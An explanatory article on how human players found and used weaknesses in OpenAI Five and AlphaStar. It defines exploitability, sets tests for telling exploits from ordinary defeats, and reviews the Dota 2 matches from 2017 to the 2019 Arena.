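# Human players finding exploits in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

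## What it means to exploit a game-playing agent

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that learned to play competitive video games well enough to beat professionals. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II. Both had their best-known successes between December 2018 and October 2019, when some people also found ways to beat them.

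In April 2019 OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five for a few days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games and lost 42. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that ten of those losses came against a single team. If every team had had the same 0.6% chance of winning a game, a team would have needed about 1,700 games to collect ten wins, which would take weeks of nonstop play. So that team was either much better than the others or had found a weakness in the program's play that the others had missed, or both. Telling these explanations apart takes some game theory and some background on how the programs learned.

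### The two games

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, with bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins when it destroys the main building in the other base, called the ancient. Players earn gold, partly by killing small computer-controlled units, and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and both teams act continuously instead of taking turns. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 choices a game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes, so it is fair to count the team as one player.

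StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races, starts with a small base and a few workers, and gathers resources to build an economy and an army at the same time. A player who loses every building loses the game, which typically lasts about ten minutes. The game runs in real time, and players see enemy units only where their own units can see them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, points out that players decide early which units to build and see the consequences much later, when the armies meet. Players therefore commit to a plan before they know what the other side is doing.

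### Policy, reinforcement learning, self-play

Such a program chooses its actions using a policy, here a neural network that takes what the program has observed so far and returns a probability for each possible action. The program draws its action from those probabilities, so two games against the same policy will differ even if the human opens both in the same way. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When training stops, the parameters stay fixed and the agent is frozen, so losing to a trick does not make it any less vulnerable to that trick in later games. OpenAI switched learning off for the public games, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

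Reinforcement learning sets the program's parameters. The program plays games and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five also received smaller rewards during the game, for instance for collecting resources. Because the algorithm learns from the games played in training, it has little information about situations that never occur in them.

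The opponents in those games come from self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its newest version and 20% against older ones, for a total of about 45,000 years of Dota (OpenAI, 2019). AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then played against a population of other agents, some of which DeepMind had trained purely to find weaknesses.

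### Exploitability

Both games are zero-sum: whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game there is a payoff that each side can guarantee itself on average, however well the other plays, and this is the value of the game. If the game treats both players alike, the value is 0. Now fix one player's policy and ask which strategy does best against it. That strategy is the best response, and the exploitability of the policy is what the best response earns above the value of the game:

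$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here $\pi$ is the fixed policy, $\sigma$ ranges over every opposing strategy, $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the opponent's expected payoff and $v$ is the value. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the quantity over the two seats, which gives the same number when the game is symmetric and the agent plays the same way in both seats.

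Take a bot that plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1. An opponent has three simple replies:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Losses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

No mix of these replies can do better than the best one, so the best response is to play paper every time. This earns an average of 0.1 per game. Since the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, the bot's exploitability is 0.1. A bot that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

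This example resembles the real cases in two ways. First, a player can exploit an agent without being good at the game. Always playing paper is the best strategy against this bot, even though it is terrible in general because anyone who notices will switch to scissors. Second, the advantage is hard to detect. Over 100 games the paper player expects to finish 10 ahead, but luck alone moves the result by about 8 in either direction. Establishing a weakness this small would take hundreds of games, so the weaknesses that human players notice in a long game like Dota 2 have to be far larger.

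### Why a high win rate can hide a bad worst case

Suppose 99 out of 100 players play a game in the usual way, and a program beats all of them. The hundredth uses an odd style that always beats the program. The program's win rate is 99%, but its exploitability is 1, the maximum, because an opponent who knows the odd style can win every game. If half the players adopt the odd style, the win rate drops to 50%, even though the program hasn't changed.

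Few people played the odd style to begin with, probably because it loses to the usual one. The program beats the usual style, the usual style beats the odd one, and the odd one beats the program. A game with loops like this is called non-transitive.

This cannot happen in a transitive game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines a game as transitive when every agent has a rating and the result between two agents depends only on the difference in their ratings. The highest-rated opponent is then the most dangerous, so a program that has beaten the best players is unlikely to lose to the rest. The paper also proves that any game of the kind it studies splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. Few games are purely one or the other, and cycles are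 common where players move simultaneously or hide information from each other. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls StarCraft highly non-transitive and warns that training for the best average win rate might produce policies that are easy to exploit. Chess has cycles too, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way ones in game records from two online servers.

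Non-transitivity also gets in the way of training. Self-play produces a new version that beats the last one, and the hope is that it beats all the earlier versions as well. In a transitive game it does. In rock-paper-scissors a learner that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then to scissors, then to rock again, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to an agent "chasing its tail". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the general result: self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but with hidden information it can cycle and leave policies that are easily exploited. (The proof is about an idealised learner. People later found exploits in strong Go programs, and Go hides nothing.)

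A style that loses to the current version also tends to drop out of the training games, so the agent stops practicing against it. A human who then plays that way puts the agent in situations that were rare or absent in its training, which is called off-distribution play. Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five to the public partly to see whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" could beat it consistently. Not all off-distribution play is an exploit, since much of it loses, and some exploits, like that of the paper player above, involve no unusual play.

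Exploitability does not reflect how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to find.

### What human wins can prove

Nobody can compute the exploitability of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, because the games are much too large to search for the true best response. But a frozen agent's policy doesn't change, so a human who tries different strategies against it is running a rough search for the best response. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and there are no draws, a human who wins a share $q$ of the games gains $2q - 1$ per game on average. The best response earns at least this much, so in a game of value 0 the agent's exploitability is at least $2q - 1$. For example, someone who wins 8 games in 10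 over a long series has shown that it is at least 0.6.

This is a lower bound, and it may be far below the true value, because strong opponents often miss most of the available gain. Timbers and colleagues trained a weak agent at Leduc poker, a very small version of the game, and played it against a near-perfect program. The program won, but it collected only about 30% of what the best response would have taken, because it played safely and did not adapt to the agent's mistakes.

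We learn even less from a failure to find an exploit. The same researchers trained an opponent to attack a chess program. It succeeded against an early version but failed against later ones, they believe because it never won a game and so had no signal to learn from. Most of the public who played OpenAI Five also never won a game, so they had no such signal.

A second agent gave a much better bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability than any human did. After the public games, Berner and colleagues trained this agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code, and it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. By the formula above, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of 1. But I think few people would say that Rerun had found an exploit, because it was a better player of the same kind, trained by self-play and not to attack OpenAI Five in particular. The formal measure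 doesn't distinguish a trick from a difference in skill, so it is too coarse for the cases with human players.

### Three tests for an exploit

An exploit usually means a way of playing that beats an agent far more often than the player's general strength predicts, and that keeps working. Ratings give a way to check the first condition. Every player on StarCraft II's public ranked ladder has a matchmaking rating, and under the approximation Vinyals and colleagues use, a player rated 568 points below an opponent should win about 16% of the time. Such a player would win at least seven games out of ten by luck only about once in 5,000 tries. Most recorded cases lack numbers this clear, so this section uses three rougher tests. A loss that passes all three counts as an exploit and one that passes none as an ordinary defeat, but many losses fall in between.

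The repetition test is whether the same player can win again, since a single win may come from luck or from a surprise that would not work twice. The test requires an agent that does not change between games and a player who knows which opponent he is facing. The second condition is often not met. For example, AlphaStar played on the ladder under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this setup does not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. Repeated wins alone do not establish an exploit, because a much better player would also win repeatedly.

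The copying test is therefore whether other players, including weaker ones, can win with the same method. If people who would normally lose to the agent start beating it after hearing about the method, then the method explains their wins. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used a stricter standard when he claimed after the public games that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" like those that hand-written bots suffer from, as PCGamesInsider.biz reported. His standard is stricter because good players may be able to copy a tactic that is still hard to carry out. The public had four days with OpenAI Five, so a method that nobody copied may just have lacked the time to spread.

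The error test is whether the win relies on a mistake that a competent human would not make. Good players often lose to each other, usually by being outplayed in ways anyone might be. An agent makes the relevant kind of mistake when it keeps falling for something that an average player would see through by the second time. Applying the test takes judgement, replays and attention to the rules in force. For example, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that reliably beat a strong Go program by steering it into ending the game in positions that the computer's scoring counted as lost. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. No competent human who knew the rules the program was playing by would have made its mistake, but the mistake is very weak evidence of how well the program played Go.

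## How players beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots before the Arena

OpenAI's first strong Dota 2 bot played a much smaller game than OpenAI Five. It played one-on-one matches in which each side controlled one hero, always Shadow Fiend, and fought along a single lane, a path that joins the two bases. A player won by killing the opposing hero twice or by destroying a tower, a defensive building on the lane. The bot learned by self-play. In August 2017 it played several professionals during the week of The International, Dota 2's annual world championship.

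OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), which announced the results, called the bot undefeated against many top professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, gives a slightly more mixed record. The bot beat Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, 10–0, and beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on the main stage. But a professional called Pajkatt won one of his three games on 7 August. Sumail, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to the 10 August version but apparently beat the previous day's version 2–1.

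### Pajkatt's magic wand

In training, the bot played against copies of itself and could buy only a few dozen combinations of items chosen by OpenAI, so it never faced any others. Pajkatt bought a magic wand early in the game. A wand gains a charge whenever a nearby enemy casts a spell, and its owner can spend the charges to regain health at once. Pajkatt baited the bot into attacking him, healed with the wand and other items, and won. According to OpenAI, the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand.

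OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the list and continued training the bot. Three days later, Sumail noticed that it was casting spells from where he could not see it, which stops the enemy's wand from gaining charges. The developers had not known about this rule. The bot probably learned the habit by training against wands, though the developers don't say so. If it did, the fix taught it a counter that nobody had programmed.

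Pajkatt's win passes the error test, because a competent human can see a wand in an opponent's inventory and knows what it does. The other two tests are harder to apply to a single win. Nobody else seems to have tried the method before OpenAI fixed the weakness, so it was probably an exploit, though it lasted less than a week.

OpenAI also describes a more general fix, which was to randomize training conditions. Its first agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but got confused against humans. It started beating people after OpenAI began varying the units' health, speed and starting level at random during training. Later, a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot. According to OpenAI (2018), the player began to lose after the team widened the random variation.

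This is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI doesn't say what the player was doing, so he may have had a trick or may just have been better than the bot. The bot was also improving very quickly for other reasons. In early May 2017 a tester rated 1,500, above only about 15% of players, was still getting better faster than the bot, but by August the bot was beating professionals. Almost anyone who beat it consistently in the spring would have been losing by the summer, even without more randomisation.

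### A thousand games at The International

OpenAI then let people at The International try to beat the bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI sorted the methods that worked into three types. It did not publish how often each type won.

The strangest method used the creeps, the small computer-controlled units that set out from each base in waves and meet in the lane. Creeps will chase an enemy hero who provokes them. Players went behind the bot's outer towers to where its creeps appeared, provoked each new wave and ran away, until dozens of creeps were following them around the map. With nothing holding them back, the player's own creeps wore down the bot's tower until it fell. This is about as clear an exploit as the Dota 2 record contains, because it takes patience more than skill, several people could copy it, and a human opponent would notice after a wave or two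 that the creeps were missing and go to find out why.

Another method was to start the game with an orb of venom, which slows the enemy when an attack lands, and a wind lace, which makes its owner walk faster. At level 1 the bot could not get away from a faster opponent, so the player quickly got the first of the two kills he needed. He then had to use his early lead to get the second. Pajkatt's win similarly depended on items that changed the odds of a fight in a way the bot did not allow for. This method also passes the copying test because anyone can buy two items, although the second kill still took some skill.

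Several strong players beat the bot more directly, by killing it at level 1 with Shadow Fiend's main spell, the raze. A raze hits a patch of ground at a set distance in front of the hero, and these players landed three to five in a short time, which OpenAI notes takes a lot of skill. The players had ratings between 6,000 and 7,000 in Dota 2's matchmaking system, where 99.99% of players are below 7,500. But the bot had beaten Blitz, a former professional rated 6,200, by 3–0, so players of this standard should usually have lost. OpenAI does not say how many attempts they made, so it is unclear whether they won more often than their ratings predict. These wins look more like ordinary defeats for the bot than exploits, because landing spells on the other hero is most of one-on-one Dota and there is no sign that the bot made a mistake a human would not make.

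Jake Kanner, a Dota commentator known as SirActionSlacks, tried to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers, the animals that carry items from the shop to a hero, but the bot still won. Perhaps the tactic failed because a courier does very little to a hero who ignores it, whereas a player who misses creeps can lose the game.

### Fixing weaknesses one at a time

OpenAI thought it could counter all three methods the way it had countered Pajkatt's. But it wrote that in five-on-five Dota such tricks "aren't exploits at all", and that a bot would have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

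In one-on-one play, a trick that gets an early kill takes the player halfway to winning. An early kill matters much less in five-on-five, where a team has to destroy the other side's base to win. In OpenAI Five's first game against OG in 2019, the humans killed three of its heroes in close succession after about five minutes, and Five still won.

The one-on-one bot had only one hero and one opposing hero to learn about, and a developer could add a missing item combination by hand. In August 2018, OpenAI Five could play 18 heroes, which allowed 11 million possible match-ups between two teams, even without counting item choices. OpenAI could not have listed the difficult cases one by one, so the remark was right in this respect.

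OpenAI had said it needed a system that could handle situations it had never seen. Instead of building one, it randomised the heroes, items and starting conditions in training so that fewer situations would be new, and it trained for much longer. It also kept some of the hand-written parts that had caused trouble in 2017, including the lists of items to buy. The matches of 2018 and 2019 therefore tested whether enough varied practice could replace the ability to handle new situations.

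### August 2018: the audience picks the heroes

Berner and colleagues list every major match that OpenAI Five played against strong human teams. These are the ones from August 2018 onwards, with game lengths rounded to the minute:

| Date | Opponent | Five's wins–losses | Length of games (minutes) | Couriers per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2018 | Commentators and ex-professionals | 2–1 | Won 22, 25; lost 36 | Five, invulnerable |
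| 9 Aug 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | Won 17; lost 49, 39 | Five, invulnerable |
| 22 Aug 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Lost 52 | One |
| 23 Aug 2018 | Big God | 0–1 | Lost 46 | One |
| 5 Oct 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | Won 49, 48, 32 | One |
| 16 Jan 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | Won 24, 25, 28, 26 | One |
| 1 Feb 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | Won 17, 32, 28 | One |
| 13 Apr 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Won 38, 21 | One |

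In August 2018, every game Five won ended within 25 minutes, and every game it lost lasted more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe an early style of play that would produce this pattern. Five looked for large team fights instead of saving up resources, won quickly if it got ahead, and could not recover if it fell behind.

The rules helped that style. A normal Dota team shares one courier, which the enemy can kill. In the 5 August match, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers constantly brought healing items, so Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. Both teams also chose from only 18 of the game's more than 100 heroes. OpenAI's rules banned items that create extra units to control, along with a few others, and set Five's reaction time at 200 milliseconds, up from 80.

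The human team on 5 August ranked in the top 0.05% of players, and four of its five members had played professionally. Five chose its own heroes in the first two games and won both. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose Five's heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad set. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* calls it a greedy line-up of only cores, the heroes who need a lot of gold before they become useful. Five's network also estimated its chance of winning. The estimate was 2.9% before the game began, according to OpenAI (2018), and never rose above 17%.

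This loss fails all three tests. It was one game, the humans won because Five was handicapped, and the audience made the mistake. Five's network learned to estimate its chances from games against itself, so the 2.9% means roughly that these heroes would lose almost every time to a team as good as Five. The humans therefore did not have to find a flaw in Five's play to win.

OpenAI said much less about the private series against Team Secret, a leading professional team. The rules were the same and both sides drafted their own heroes. Secret surrendered the first game after 17 minutes, then won the next two. There is no account of what Secret changed between games, so it seems more likely that a strong team got used to an unfamiliar opponent than that it found an exploit. No other team is recorded as beating Five twice before the public games.

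### The International 2018: paiN Gaming and Big God

Two weeks later OpenAI Five lost both of its games on stage at The International, one to paiN Gaming and one to Big God. PaiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team, was one of the 18 best in the world and had just been knocked out of the tournament. Big God was a group of Chinese stars, some of them retired. A third party chose the heroes for both sides, and each team now had one ordinary courier.

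The humans won both games in much the same way. Five fought well and had more kills than paiN, but Synced (2018) reports that it failed to press its advantage and kept losing towers. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) found that Five roughly matched its opponents on kills but earned less gold, because it moved around the map and took objectives poorly. It also spent too long on Roshan, a powerful monster whose killer gets an item that brings one hero back to life. Against Big God, it lost two towers while fighting Roshan, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018).

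Five played worse as it came under pressure. The games researcher Mike Cook followed the paiN match live, and gwern, a writer on machine learning, collected his comments. Near the end, one of Five's heroes cast its most important spell with no enemies nearby, and another used a disabling spell on a single small monster. Five also misused a refresher shard, an item that appears only when Roshan dies for the third time. Cook thought the bots probably had little experience with it. If so, this was an example of the unfamiliar situations OpenAI had worried about in 2017.

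OpenAI had started training with a single courier only six days before, but it did not believe this explained the losses. Team Secret's two wins over Five support that view, because they came while the extra couriers were still in place. The preparation was hurried in other ways too. Berner and colleagues admit that they tried risky settings in the last few days because they doubted Five was good enough. An OpenAI engineer told The Register that after the loss to paiN, the team changed the rewards overnight, giving less for kills and gold in the hope of making Five focus on winning.

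So Big God did not face quite the same agent as paiN, and neither team played twice, which rules out the repetition test. Three professional teams beat Five in long games within two weeks, which suggests that surviving the early attacks was a good general plan, but no weaker team is known to have copied it and won. PC Gamer reports that both teams trapped the bots in places they had not learned to escape from. That would pass the error test, but the teams seem to have done it for fun, and nobody credits it with deciding either game. Overall, these were ordinary defeats by better players, who made good use of a real weakness in long games.

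### April 2019: OG tries to find a weakness

OpenAI trained Five for about another eight months, and by April it had used eight times as much computing power as the version that lost in August. The new version beat the old one in 99.9% of games, although OpenAI notes that the comparison favours the new version because it had trained on the current release of Dota 2. Five also won all ten of its private games against three professional teams. Two of its wins over Team Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes, so it was no longer losing every long game.

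On 13 April Five played OG, the winners of The International in 2018. The pool was down to 17 heroes, and items that create illusions or summon extra units were still banned. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), OpenAI's developers told the audience that these items would give Five an unfair advantage because it could control many units at once without delay. Berner and colleagues write that they wanted to avoid the technical work of teaching Five to control several units. Both reasons may be true, but the ban also protected Five from a part of the game it had never learned.

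According to Win.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG went into the first game thinking that Five was weak against early ambushes and could not deal with randomness. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen therefore played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in the middle lane, an unusual lane for that hero. Sébastien Debs played Viper and killed Five's creeps before they reached the fighting. This resembles the creep trick from 2017, which also left the bot's side of the lane without creeps.

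The draft seemed to go badly for OG. Their first pick, Earthshaker, raised Five's estimate of its own chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. That estimate assumes that opponents play a hero about as well as Five does, and Five played Earthshaker poorly, so it probably overstated how much the pick hurt OG. By the same estimate, OG's unusual choice of Riki did not lower their chances.

The plan worked for a while. OG got their three quick kills after five minutes, and at 18 minutes they had just killed another hero and destroyed a tower. They asked for Five's current estimate of its chance of winning. Within a minute Five had won a team fight, killed three of OG's heroes and announced that its chance was above 95%. Less than two minutes later it had broken through the middle of OG's defences. Five won the second game in 21 minutes, though OG did not use untested tactics in that game.

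OG's attempt therefore failed. Their unusual play won some early exchanges, but Five won the fights that mattered. Two games were too few to show whether Five had exploitable flaws, and OG used their prepared tactics in only one of them. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, one of OG's players, said afterwards that they would surely win at least one game in five, and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50, which they never got to do. He thought Five had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision, the control of which parts of the map each side can see. Irpan (2019), who reported the interview in a blog post, took it as an expression of pride in how quickly people learn from a few examples.

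The restrictions may also have hidden a weakness. A participant in the forum discussion that gwern started about the match argued that teams usually counter a group attack by split-pushing, which means attacking buildings elsewhere on the map while avoiding team fights. The best heroes for this are highly mobile, and he thought none of them were among the 17. Another participant added that professionals had no reason to practise a 17-hero version of Dota that they would never play in a tournament.

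Five days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against Five under similar rules. Irpan expected somebody to find a gimmicky strategy that Five could not handle, and he thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

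## OpenAI Five Arena: 7,257 games and the tactics behind 42 losses

OpenAI ran the public games on a website called OpenAI Five Arena, which opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April 2019 and closed just before midnight on Sunday. Anyone with an account on Steam, the platform that distributes Dota 2, could request a server and play, either against Five in a team of five humans or in a cooperative mode with some of the bots as teammates. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to learn to what extent Five was exploitable or could "otherwise be reliably beaten". It had known that clever strategies would beat its one-on-one bot, but did not know whether they would beat Five.

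Players chose from the same 17 heroes as OG, under much the same rules. They also faced a frozen agent, so a team that found a weakness could keep using it for the rest of the event. During the Arena, David Farhi, one of the developers, said in a Reddit Q&A archived by gwern that the team had exported a copy of the network a few days earlier. Training continued, but OpenAI did not expect to swap in a newer copy because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk. Five did not learn from the public games either. Farhi said that human games would have been lost among the millions that Five played against itself, and that all the public games so far amounted to less data than about a minute of training.

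### What the totals show

The Arena drew 39,356 players from 225 countries, according to Berner and colleagues. OpenAI's tally after closing, which Engadget reproduced, has 35,466 cooperative games and 7,257 competitive ones. The competitive games involved 3,193 teams, which played an average of 2.3 games each. OpenAI Five lost 42 of these games, to 29 different teams.

Five's 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, all of which OpenAI counted as wins for Five. These games make up 44% of Five's wins. Five lost 42 of the 4,117 games that were played to the end, or 1.0%, compared with 0.58% of all games.

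Which figure is fairer depends on why people left. If they quit only when they were certain to lose, 0.58% is right. If they quit for reasons unrelated to the game, the abandoned games would have gone like the others and 1.0% is right. Berner and colleagues say that people often abandoned losing games and that a small number probably left for technical or personal reasons. Some left straight after hero selection, when the line-ups looked bad. This may have happened a lot, because in 2018 Five picked its heroes by evaluating every possible pair of line-ups. Irpan calculated that 17 heroes allow about 9.8 million cases, few enough for a computer to check. If OpenAI kept this method in 2019, many human teams would have been behind before play began. The true loss rate probably lies between the two figures, closer to the lower one.

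The first human win came in game 459, after six hours and nine minutes, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. The games news site ONE Esports reports that they won in 45 minutes with a kill score of 34–24. It also mentions allegations of cheating without explaining them. If the win was genuine, it looks like Five's defeats in 2018, when strong professionals survived the early attacks and won long games with many fights.

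Most of the other winners were very good too. GamesBeat reports that the 115 people who beat Five had an average solo rating of 6,500, and that 63% of them held Immortal, the top rank. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile of players, so the average winner was well inside the top 5%. Irpan was right that somebody would find a strategy Five could not handle, but ordinary players very rarely won, so skill mattered more than he expected.

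Sources disagree about how many teams won the 42 games. The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* gives 22, and WIN.gg gives 42, probably by mistaking games for teams. Berner and colleagues give 29, which is the best figure because they had the records and several more months to check them. But 29 conflicts with Engadget's report that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. Those four teams account for at least 19 wins, which leaves at most 23 for the other 25 teams, and each of them needs at least one. So either a streak figure is wrong or OpenAI changed what it counted as a team. It may, for example, have counted a line-up with one substitute as a new team. That would also explain why only 115 people won, when 29 full teams have 145 places.

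### Ten wins in a row

Engadget and GamesBeat report that a single team won 10 of the 42 games humans won in the Arena (24%), and ONE Esports describes those wins as a streak. All three reports probably rely on the same OpenAI summary, so they do not confirm each other.

If a team wins each game with probability $p$, it wins ten in a row with probability $p^{10}$, which is below 5% whenever $p$ is below 0.74. So at 95% confidence, the team's true win rate was at least 74%.

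That calculation would be fair if somebody had picked the team in advance and then watched it play ten games. In fact the team got attention because of its streak, and among thousands of teams the luckiest will look better than it is. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of teams that could have produced the streak:

| Treating the streak as | Lowest plausible win rate |
|---|---|
| The record of a team picked in advance | 74% |
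| The best among the 29 winning teams | 53% |
| The best among all 3,193 teams | 33% |

The correction in the last row is too harsh, because most teams played far too few games to win ten. But it also doesn't account for picking the best ten games from a longer record. No source gives the team's other results, so the team may have lost several games before the streak while it worked out what to do, or some afterwards.

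Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the ten straight wins. According to GamesBeat, the teams that won at least once had a win rate of 24%. (The ten-win team's share of all wins is also 24%, by coincidence.) If that rate covers all their games together, the winning teams played about 175 games. A team with a 24% chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1.6 million tries. The ten-win team was doing something the others were not, or doing the same thing much better.

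The ten-win team is much more likely to have learned how to beat Five in particular than to have won through general strength alone. Five won all 12 of its games against professional teams between October 2018 and the OG match. By the same kind of calculation, a professional team's chance of winning a game was at most about 22%. It was probably lower still against the Arena version, since many of those games were against earlier and weaker versions. Even the lowest estimate for the ten-win team is 33%. To reach that through general strength alone, an unnamed team would have had to be clearly better at Dota than the professionals Five had beaten, including the reigning world champions. The professionals had less chance to learn how to beat Five because they played it only two to four times each.

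### How the team won

ONE Esports gives the fullest description of the team's four-part method. None of the parts is unusual in Dota, but each depends on a rule of the game.

The team's basic plan was split-pushing, which meant pushing the lanes and avoiding team fights. Dota's map has three lanes, and both sides send a wave of creeps down each one at regular intervals. A team has to destroy a lane's towers in order, starting with the outermost, but needs to break through only one lane to reach the ancient.

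This took them out of the part of the game that Five played best. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) attributed Five's win over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions in fights. Five kept its creeps far forward in nearly every lane, which left its heroes free to move as a group. It also paid gold to revive dead heroes at once. It could afford this because it spread its gold evenly across the team, so no single hero cost very much to revive. Killing Five's heroes therefore gained a human team less time than usual, which made fighting a poor choice even for players who could sometimes win.

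The ten-win team split-pushed without the highly mobile heroes that a commenter in gwern's discussion had thought the tactic needed. The pool did contain some heroes who can escape quickly. OpenAI's 2018 list, from which it later dropped only Lich, includes Riki, who can turn invisible, and Queen of Pain, who can teleport short distances. No source lists the heroes the team chose.

A team that spreads out leaves its own base open to five attackers at once. The players countered this by cutting creeps, which means going behind the front line and killing an enemy wave before it arrives. Under a rule called backdoor protection, all buildings except the outermost towers take less damage and quickly recover lost health unless the attackers' creeps are close by. When Five's heroes reached these buildings without a wave, they could hardly damage them.

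Cutting creeps also helps a team attack. With no enemy wave to stop them, the team's own creeps continue down the lane and disable the protection on the enemy's buildings when they arrive. Players had used a cruder form of the tactic against the one-on-one bot in 2017. Sébastien Debs had also tried it for OG, but Five won the fights in that game anyway. The ten-win team cut creeps and also refused to fight.

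Heroes who go behind enemy lines alone risk a gank, an ambush by several opponents. The players used invisibility to escape these ambushes, and to attack buildings and then flee. Attacking ends most kinds of invisibility, and towers reveal nearby hidden heroes, so it mainly helps players arrive and leave. Human teams respond with items that reveal hidden heroes, and learn to expect an attack when an opponent disappears from the map. ONE Esports reports that Five had not properly worked out how to deal with invisibility.

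The last step was a quick attack on the ancient, which nobody can damage until the two towers in front of it have fallen. The players had bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and they destroyed the ancient before Five could protect it. A team can win this way even when it is behind in kills and gold.

This last failure is strong evidence that the team's method passes the error test. Competent Dota players know that defending an exposed ancient comes before everything else, and every hero can carry a scroll that teleports its owner to a friendly building within seconds. A human team that had lost its base this way would leave someone at home in the next game. Five was frozen and had no memory of earlier games, so it could make the same mistake ten times. The streak shows that the method also passes the repetition test.

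The copying test is harder to apply. ONE Esports mentions Reddit threads and Discord servers where players discussed how to exploit Five's weaknesses. In the Reddit session with the developers, one player named split-pushing as a weakness, along with spells that damage an area of ground. Another had watched some of the human wins and thought that Five only reacted to what it could see. This player wrote that a human team would set a trap for a hero who kept split-pushing the same lane. These comments independently support part of the ONE Esports account, but they don't show that anyone copied the whole method. Three other teams reportedly won three games in a row, and nobody has described how.

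Searches in English and Russian turn up no name for the ten-win team, no replays of its games and no account by its players. ONE Esports does not say who described the team's play or whether the team used all four parts in every game. Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI said during the Arena that the developers planned to publish an analysis of the results and replay files, but Berner and colleagues' account of the Arena gives totals and no tactics. No published description has surfaced for the 31 human wins other than this team's ten and Alpha Red's.

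### Brockman's claim about easy exploits

Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found easy exploits in Five. He described the Arena as a test in which the entire internet was trying to break it, and said the Dota community had teamed up to catalogue every weakness. He added that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and "hard to subvert".

There is good evidence that no easy trick for beating OpenAI Five spread among players. If one had, new teams should have started winning much more often as the weekend went on. WIN.gg reports that three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. Berner and colleagues count another 26 teams that won for the first time in the remaining 6,257 games, about four per 1,000. If The Verge's total of 22 winning teams is right, the rate did not rise at all. The winners' high ratings also suggest that no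 such trick spread, since it would have let ordinary players win.

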